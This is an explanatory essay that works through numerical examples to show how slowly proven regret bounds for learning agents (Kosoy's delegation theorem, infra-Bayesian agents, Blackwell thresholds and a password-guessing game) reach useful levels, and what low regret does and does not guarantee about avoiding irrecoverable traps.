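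The agenda has moved towards explicit bounds for a finite number of rounds, partly through work on easier settings. In bandits, actions have no lasting effects, and in episodic settings their effects end with the episode. If the two buttons returned at the start of every episode, an agent that pressed the wrong one would lose only that episode and could press the right one in the next. For infra-Bayesian agents in a single run, the main guarantee is still Kosoy's theorem that communicating infra-POMDPs are learnable, which shows that regret vanishes in the limit but gives no rate. The delegation theorem covers a single run at a fixed γ, but it requires an adviser and ordinary, fully specified hypotheses.

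The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues implemented in 2026 has no theorem of this kind. They report that their regret bounds are better than those of classical methods but still linear in the number of steps. In one experiment, the agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 30% and 70%. In risky worlds, the 70% arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. Aryal and colleagues call this arm a trap, but it isn't one in Kosoy's sense because the agent can always switch to the other arm afterwards.

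When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that expected only 1% to be risky had a median regret of 610, compared with 9.6 for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the right prior. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to 99 such pulls.

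These figures compare the agent with a policy that knows which world it is in. The 99 pulls add no regret by the standard of Appel and Kosoy's theorems, because the agent can be sure of no more than the 0.3 per pull from the arm that is never dangerous.

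## How to judge a rate

Suppose an agent takes one step per second and its designers want it to do well over ten years, or about 3 × 10⁸ steps. They need to know how low they can prove its regret to be at that horizon. This depends not only on the exponent of the regret bound but also on its constants, the horizon at which it starts to apply, and how it grows with the size of the problem. Even a low regret can be compatible with very different outcomes in a single run.

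### What each exponent costs

If regret is proportional to (1 − γ)^a, halving it takes a horizon 2^(1/a) times as long. With a constant of 1, the three exponents in Kosoy's single-run bounds compare as follows:

| Exponent | To halve regret, multiply the horizon by | Horizon for a regret of 0.01 | Horizon for a regret of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 10⁴ steps (3 hours) | 10⁶ steps (12 days) |
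| 1/3 | 8 | 10⁶ steps (12 days) | 10⁹ steps (32 years) |
| 1/4 | 16 | 10⁸ steps (3 years) | 10¹² steps (32,000 years) |

Kosoy's bound for random environments without traps has an exponent of 1/2, but its logarithm makes it slightly worse than the rate in the first row. Starting from a horizon of 10,000 steps, halving √((1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))) requires a horizon 4.7 times as long.

With a constant of 1, even an exponent of 1/4 would be enough for the ten-year agent, since its regret would be at most 0.0075. But constants are rarely 1, and a better exponent can come with a worse constant. For example, the bound 100/√T is higher than 1/T^(1/4) at every horizon below 10⁸ steps, or about three of the agent's ten years.

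### The delegation bound in numbers

In the theorem on delegation, Kosoy bounds the regret under every hypothesis by

C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) · (1 − γ))^(1/4).

N is the number of hypotheses and A the number of actions. The adviser takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε, and t is roughly the number of rewards that can be lost to a recoverable mistake, averaged over the hypotheses. The paper proves that some constant C works but doesn't give its value.

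Let N be 10, ε 0.1, A 5, t 10 and C 1. Apart from 1 − γ, the factors in the bracket multiply to 10⁶ × 2.3 × 15 × 11, or 3.8 × 10⁸. For a regret bound of 0.1, the whole bracket must equal 0.0001, which requires a horizon of about 3.8 × 10¹² steps, or 120,000 years at one step per second. For the ten-year agent, the bound is 1.05, which is uninformative because regret never exceeds 1.

Most of this comes from the number of hypotheses:

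| Hypotheses | Horizon for a regret of 0.1 under every hypothesis | Horizon for an average regret of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.3 × 10⁷ steps (2 years) | 4.6 × 10⁶ steps (53 days) |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ steps (1,300 years) | 6.6 × 10⁷ steps (2 years) |
| 10 | 3.8 × 10¹² steps (120,000 years) | 3.8 × 10⁸ steps (12 years) |
| 2²⁰, about a million | 3.0 × 10⁴³ steps | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ steps |

The two horizons differ so much because Kosoy multiplies the bound by N to get from the average to the worst case. With an exponent of 1/4, a factor of N in the bound becomes a factor of N⁴ in the horizon. The last row is not extreme, since an agent unsure about 20 independent yes-or-no facts has about a million hypotheses. In *Entropic Regret I*, Kosoy acknowledges that the bound grows as a power of the number of hypotheses, while the rest of the field usually allows every transition rule on a fixed set of states,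 which gives uncountably many hypotheses. Kosoy's later bounds therefore depend on the entropy of the prior or on dimensions of the hypothesis class.

The constant C has an equally large effect. Every horizon in the table would be 10,000 times longer if C were 10 instead of 1, and 10,000 times shorter if C were 0.1. Because C is unknown, the theorem doesn't guarantee a regret of 0.1 at any particular horizon.

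Dividing time more finely doesn't get around the problem either. If the agent acts ten times per second instead of once, its ten years contain ten times as many steps, but a mistake that took ten steps to correct now takes about a hundred. So t + 1 rises from 11 to about 101, and the bound hardly changes.

These horizons show what the theorem can guarantee, but the algorithm may need far less time. Suppose there are ten buttons, only one of which leads to Heaven, and the adviser again presses the right one with a probability of just over 10% and otherwise waits. As long as the agent doesn't discard hypotheses that have a probability of 10%, it still wastes only about nine steps, so regret falls to 0.1 at a horizon of about 80 steps. For the same problem, with C = 1, the bound reaches 0.1 only at a horizon of about 10¹² steps.

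The gap is large because the proof has to cover much harder cases and makes pessimistic assumptions, such as counting any interval with a delegation as entirely lost. A poor bound is therefore only weak evidence that an algorithm is slow, though a good one would strongly suggest that it is fast.

For comparison, *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) shows that an agent without an adviser has a total loss, averaged over the prior, of at most order τS√(AT). S is the number of states, and τ is an upper limit on the time it takes to estimate any policy's average reward accurately. With τ = 10, ten states and five actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average loss per step falls to 0.1 after 5 million steps, or 58 days. The delegation bound in the table takes 12 years to reach the same level with ten hypotheses. Part of the difference arises because a delegating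 agent can also face traps, which make its problem harder.

### When the bound starts to apply

The delegation theorem holds only if γ is above the Blackwell threshold of every hypothesis. Suppose one plan gives a reward of 0.5 at every step forever. Another gives nothing for 1,000 steps, then 0.51 at every step forever, so its utility is 0.51γ¹⁰⁰⁰. The second plan is better only when the horizon is longer than about 50,000 steps.

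The algorithm in the theorem follows the long-run optimal policy of whichever hypothesis it has drawn. Here that policy is the second plan at every horizon. At a horizon of 1,000 steps, the second plan has a utility of 0.19, so the agent would lose 0.31 even if it knew the environment perfectly. At 10,000 steps it would still lose 0.04. Above the threshold, an agent that sticks to the first plan has a regret of at most 0.01. A designer who can accept that much regret doesn't need the agent to find the second plan, but the theorem still doesn't apply below the threshold.

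If the later reward were 0.5001 instead of 0.51, the threshold would be at about 5 million steps. In *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Denis (2019) uses a similar example, with a small reward now and a larger one H steps away, to show that the discount factor an agent needs can be arbitrarily close to 1. Denis also points out that a high enough discount factor may not be enough if the agent only estimates the values of its options. At a horizon of 60,000 steps, the plans with rewards of 0.5 and 0.51 differ in utility by less than 0.002, so a small estimation error can make the agent choose the first plan and give up the higher long-run reward.

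Language models that learn to reason can face the same trade-off. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a discount to encourage shorter answers, and warns that a discount factor too far from 1 may favour a policy that gives shorter answers but succeeds less often. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time after 1,000 steps of reasoning and 80% of the time after 100. The longer reasoning has the higher discounted reward only if the horizon is above about 7,600 steps.

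Every finite Markov decision process has a Blackwell threshold. As *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains, γ passes through finitely many intervals as it rises from 0 to 1, each with its own optimal policy. But you can't find the threshold by raising γ until the best policy seems to stop changing. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) give an example where one action is best for γ below 0.25, another from 0.25 to 0.5, and the first again after that. They prove that the better of two policies can change any number of times, at any chosen discount factors.

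To be sure of exceeding the threshold, a designer therefore needs an upper bound on it. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived one that holds for all finite Markov decision processes whose rewards and probabilities are fractions with a known common denominator. Some such restriction is necessary because the difference between two plans could otherwise be arbitrarily small. For ten states, probabilities in multiples of 10% and rewards no larger than 1, their bound rules out thresholds only at horizons of more than 10⁵⁰⁰ steps.

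Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, reduce this enormously. Let n be the number of states, M the common denominator of the probabilities and W the largest reward, with all rewards whole numbers. They prove that the threshold horizon is never more than about

4 · W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · (n + 1 choose ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋),

and that in some environments it is at least (2W − 1)Mⁿ⁻¹. For n = 10, M = 10 and W = 1, the hardest threshold thus lies between 10⁹ and 1.8 × 10¹² steps, or between 32 and 59,000 years for an agent that takes one step per second.

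In the hard environment, the agent starts in a state where it can stay for a reward of 0 or accept a reward of −1 for a 10% chance of moving to the first of nine further states. From each of the first eight, it moves on with probability 10% and otherwise returns to the start. In the last state, it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching that state, so trying is worthwhile only if the horizon is longer than about a billion steps.

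This threshold matters much more than the one at 50,000 steps. At a horizon of 10¹¹ steps, an agent that keeps buying tickets averages about 0.98 per step, while one that never buys any gets nothing. The delegation theorem requires γ to be above the threshold of every hypothesis, so it doesn't apply to the ten-year agent if even one hypothesis is of this kind, however unlikely that hypothesis is.

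Allamigeon and colleagues show that the threshold horizon can grow faster than any power of the number of states, even in deterministic environments. A much shorter horizon is enough for an agent that only needs the best long-run average. For deterministic environments, Allamigeon and colleagues cite an older bound of 8Wn³ steps, where n is the number of states. With ten states and W = 1, the bound is 8,000 steps.

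Many bounds for undiscounted problems also start to apply only late, because their main term is the largest one only in very long runs. Learning theorists call this delay the burn-in cost. Because of it, the earlier efficient algorithm in Zamir and colleagues' comparison needed about 10⁵⁶ steps to reach the best rate. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm with the best possible regret and no burn-in cost for episodic Markov decision processes, where the rules may differ from one step of the episode to the next.

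### The password game

A designer would like the bound to depend on how much the agent has to learn rather than on the number of hypotheses or states. In bandits, regret grows with the square root of the entropy of the prior, which measures the missing information. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers a similar bound for environments without traps, where the total loss might be at most a power of the environment's description length, times a power of its diameter, times T^(1−a) for some positive a. The diameter is the number of steps needed to get from any state to any other under the best policy for doing so.

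Kosoy rules this out with a game about guessing an n-bit password, in which the agent enters one bit per step. Once it has entered all n bits correctly, it reaches a state with a reward of 1 at every step, where it can stay indefinitely. If any bit is wrong, it has to start again. Every other state gives a reward of 0.

The description consists of the rules, which are short, and the n-bit password. The diameter is also small. For a 40-bit password, an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in fewer than 80 steps. A wrong attempt rules out only one password, so an agent that doesn't know the password needs 2³⁹ attempts on average. At 40 steps per attempt, that is 2.2 × 10¹³ steps, or 700,000 years at one step per second.

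Suppose the loss were at most the description length times the diameter times √T. With 40 bits and a diameter of 80, the bound after 2⁴⁰ steps would be about 3.4 billion rewards. But in that time the agent can try only one in 40 of the possible passwords, so for some passwords it loses almost all of the roughly 1.1 trillion rewards. Raising the description length and the diameter to higher powers only postpones the problem to longer passwords. At T = 2ⁿ the agent loses nearly all of its 2ⁿ rewards, while the bound is a power of n times 2^(n(1−a)), which is smaller once n is large enough.

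The proven bounds don't conflict with this example, because they grow with quantities as large as the search. The game with a 40-bit password has about a trillion hypotheses and a trillion states. As a bandit, it would need a trillion arms, and bandit bounds also grow with the number of arms.

The class of password games is learnable because the agent can recover from any wrong attempt and will find any given password if the horizon is long enough. Learnability therefore doesn't distinguish a game that takes minutes from one that takes longer than human history. A useful bound has to include a quantity that distinguishes them, and that quantity can't be the description length or the diameter.

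### Succeeding on the first attempt

Kosoy objected in 2018 that known regret bounds have the form of trial and error. The agent needs many episodes if the environment resets, and many times the mixing time if it doesn't. The mixing time is roughly how long the environment takes to settle down after a change. In the posterior sampling example above, 5 million steps is 500,000 times the averaging time of ten steps. In the delegation bound above, with ten hypotheses, the horizon is about 350 billion times t + 1.

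An agent with a model of its environment should often be able to do better, because it can use the model to predict what will happen over periods much longer than any it has observed. The first probe to reach Pluto flew for more than nine years, and its engineers planned the course without thousands of failed attempts by using laws of motion that people had worked out from other evidence. Kosoy expects at least this much of a superintelligent AI, which should be able to carry out a very important plan on its first attempt.

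In the password game, nothing that happens in a failed attempt reveals the rest of the password, so an agent can't use a model to avoid the search. A bound without trial and error can therefore hold only for classes where short or small-scale observations are informative about long-term consequences. Kosoy hoped to find such classes among environments with a hierarchical structure, and hoped that this structure would also reduce the computation an agent needs. In some of these environments, slow processes depend on fast ones only through their average behaviour. In others, the agent can first learn what general kind of environment it is in and then fill in the details. Neither the delegation bound nor the bound for random environments without traps uses hierarchical structure.

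### What a regret of 0.01 may consist of

Suppose the best policy gets a reward of 1 at every step. At a horizon of 10,000 steps, a regret of 0.01 is an expected loss of 100 rewards. Three agents can have this regret for different reasons:

| Agent | Loss in most runs | Loss in the worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 0.99 at every step | 100 | 100 |
| Gets nothing for the first 100 steps, then 1 | 100 | 100 |
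| Goes to Hell at the first step with probability 1% | 0 | everything |

Few people would be indifferent between the first agent and the third if the run were humanity's future. But because regret is an expected value, the definition of learnability doesn't distinguish a small shortfall at every step from a small chance of losing everything. Taking the limit doesn't separate them either. If one family of agents has a shortfall of 1/√T at every step, and another has a probability of 1/√T of going to Hell, their regret vanishes at the same rate.

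Low regret limits the chance of disaster to some extent. In this example, the probability of losing everything can't be higher than the regret. But establishing safety this way requires a very long horizon. To show that the probability is at most one in a million, a designer would need a regret of one in a million. With an exponent of 1/2 and a constant of 1, that takes a horizon of 10¹² steps. With the delegation bound for ten hypotheses and C = 1, it takes 3.8 × 10³² steps.

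A separate bound on the chance of disaster can be much tighter, and the proof of the delegation theorem contains one. The agent can fall into a trap only if it has discarded the true hypothesis, which happens with an average probability of at most (N − 1)η, where η is the threshold for discarding. In the example with a horizon of 3.8 × 10¹² steps, Kosoy's formula sets η to 0.001. The chance of falling into a trap is then at most 0.9% on average and 9% under any single hypothesis. So the chance of falling into a trap could account for nearly all of a guaranteed regret of 0.1.

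A designer who cares more about avoiding ruin than avoiding small losses can choose a lower η. If η is one in a million, the chance of falling into a trap is at most 0.009% under any hypothesis. One term of the regret bound is proportional to 1/η², so keeping that term the same size requires a horizon a million times longer, about 4 × 10¹⁸ steps. That is extremely long, but proving the same level of safety from the regret bound alone would take about 6 × 10²⁴ steps.

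Regret also doesn't measure how much work the adviser has to do. An agent that always delegates to a perfect adviser has no regret, but it isn't much use to the adviser. Kosoy's separate bound on delegations, again with C = 1, gives a probability of at most 20% that the agent delegates more than 6.3 million times at the horizon of 3.8 × 10¹² steps. If each step takes one second, 6.3 million delegations take 73 days of the adviser's time, spread over 120,000 years.

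Other bounds would distinguish the remaining cases in the table. A limit below 1% on the probability that a run loses more than, say, 200 rewards would exclude the third agent. A limit on the loss in the first 100 steps would exclude the second agent, which matters if the agent runs a power station during those steps.

### A practical time frame

The standard in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is that an AI should get enough information to learn human values "within a practical time frame". For the ten-year agent and a regret of 0.1, some of the main results compare as follows:

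| Result | Horizon for a regret of 0.1 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit with two arms | about 3,000 steps (50 minutes) | nothing |
| Posterior sampling, single run | about 5 million steps (58 days) | constants and logarithms; average over a prior |
| Kosoy's bound for random environments without traps | unknown | the theorem holds only in the limit |
| Delegation with ten hypotheses | 3.8 × 10¹² steps (120,000 years) if C = 1 | the value of C |
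| Communicating infra-POMDPs | unknown | any rate |

Only the first result is known to meet the standard, and it covers a two-armed problem in which actions have no lasting consequences. Posterior sampling may well meet it for small environments. The delegation bound would meet it for two hypotheses if C were 1, since the horizon would be about two years, but C is unknown. In Kosoy's 2017 theorem, the agent does have to learn what its adviser values, but the theorem shows only that regret vanishes in the limit.

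Getting enough information in time is also of little use if the agent can't process it. Kosoy's overview lists the classes for which researchers can approximate the Bayes-optimal policy in polynomial time, such as Markov decision processes with few states. All of them exclude traps, most don't favour simple hypotheses, and none is rich enough for a sophisticated model of the world. If traps are possible, a few deterministic hypotheses are enough to make it NP-hard to come close to the Bayes-optimal policy. To meet the standard in the real world, an agent will therefore need a class with more structure than these or help from an adviser, and no one has yet proved a practical rate for either.
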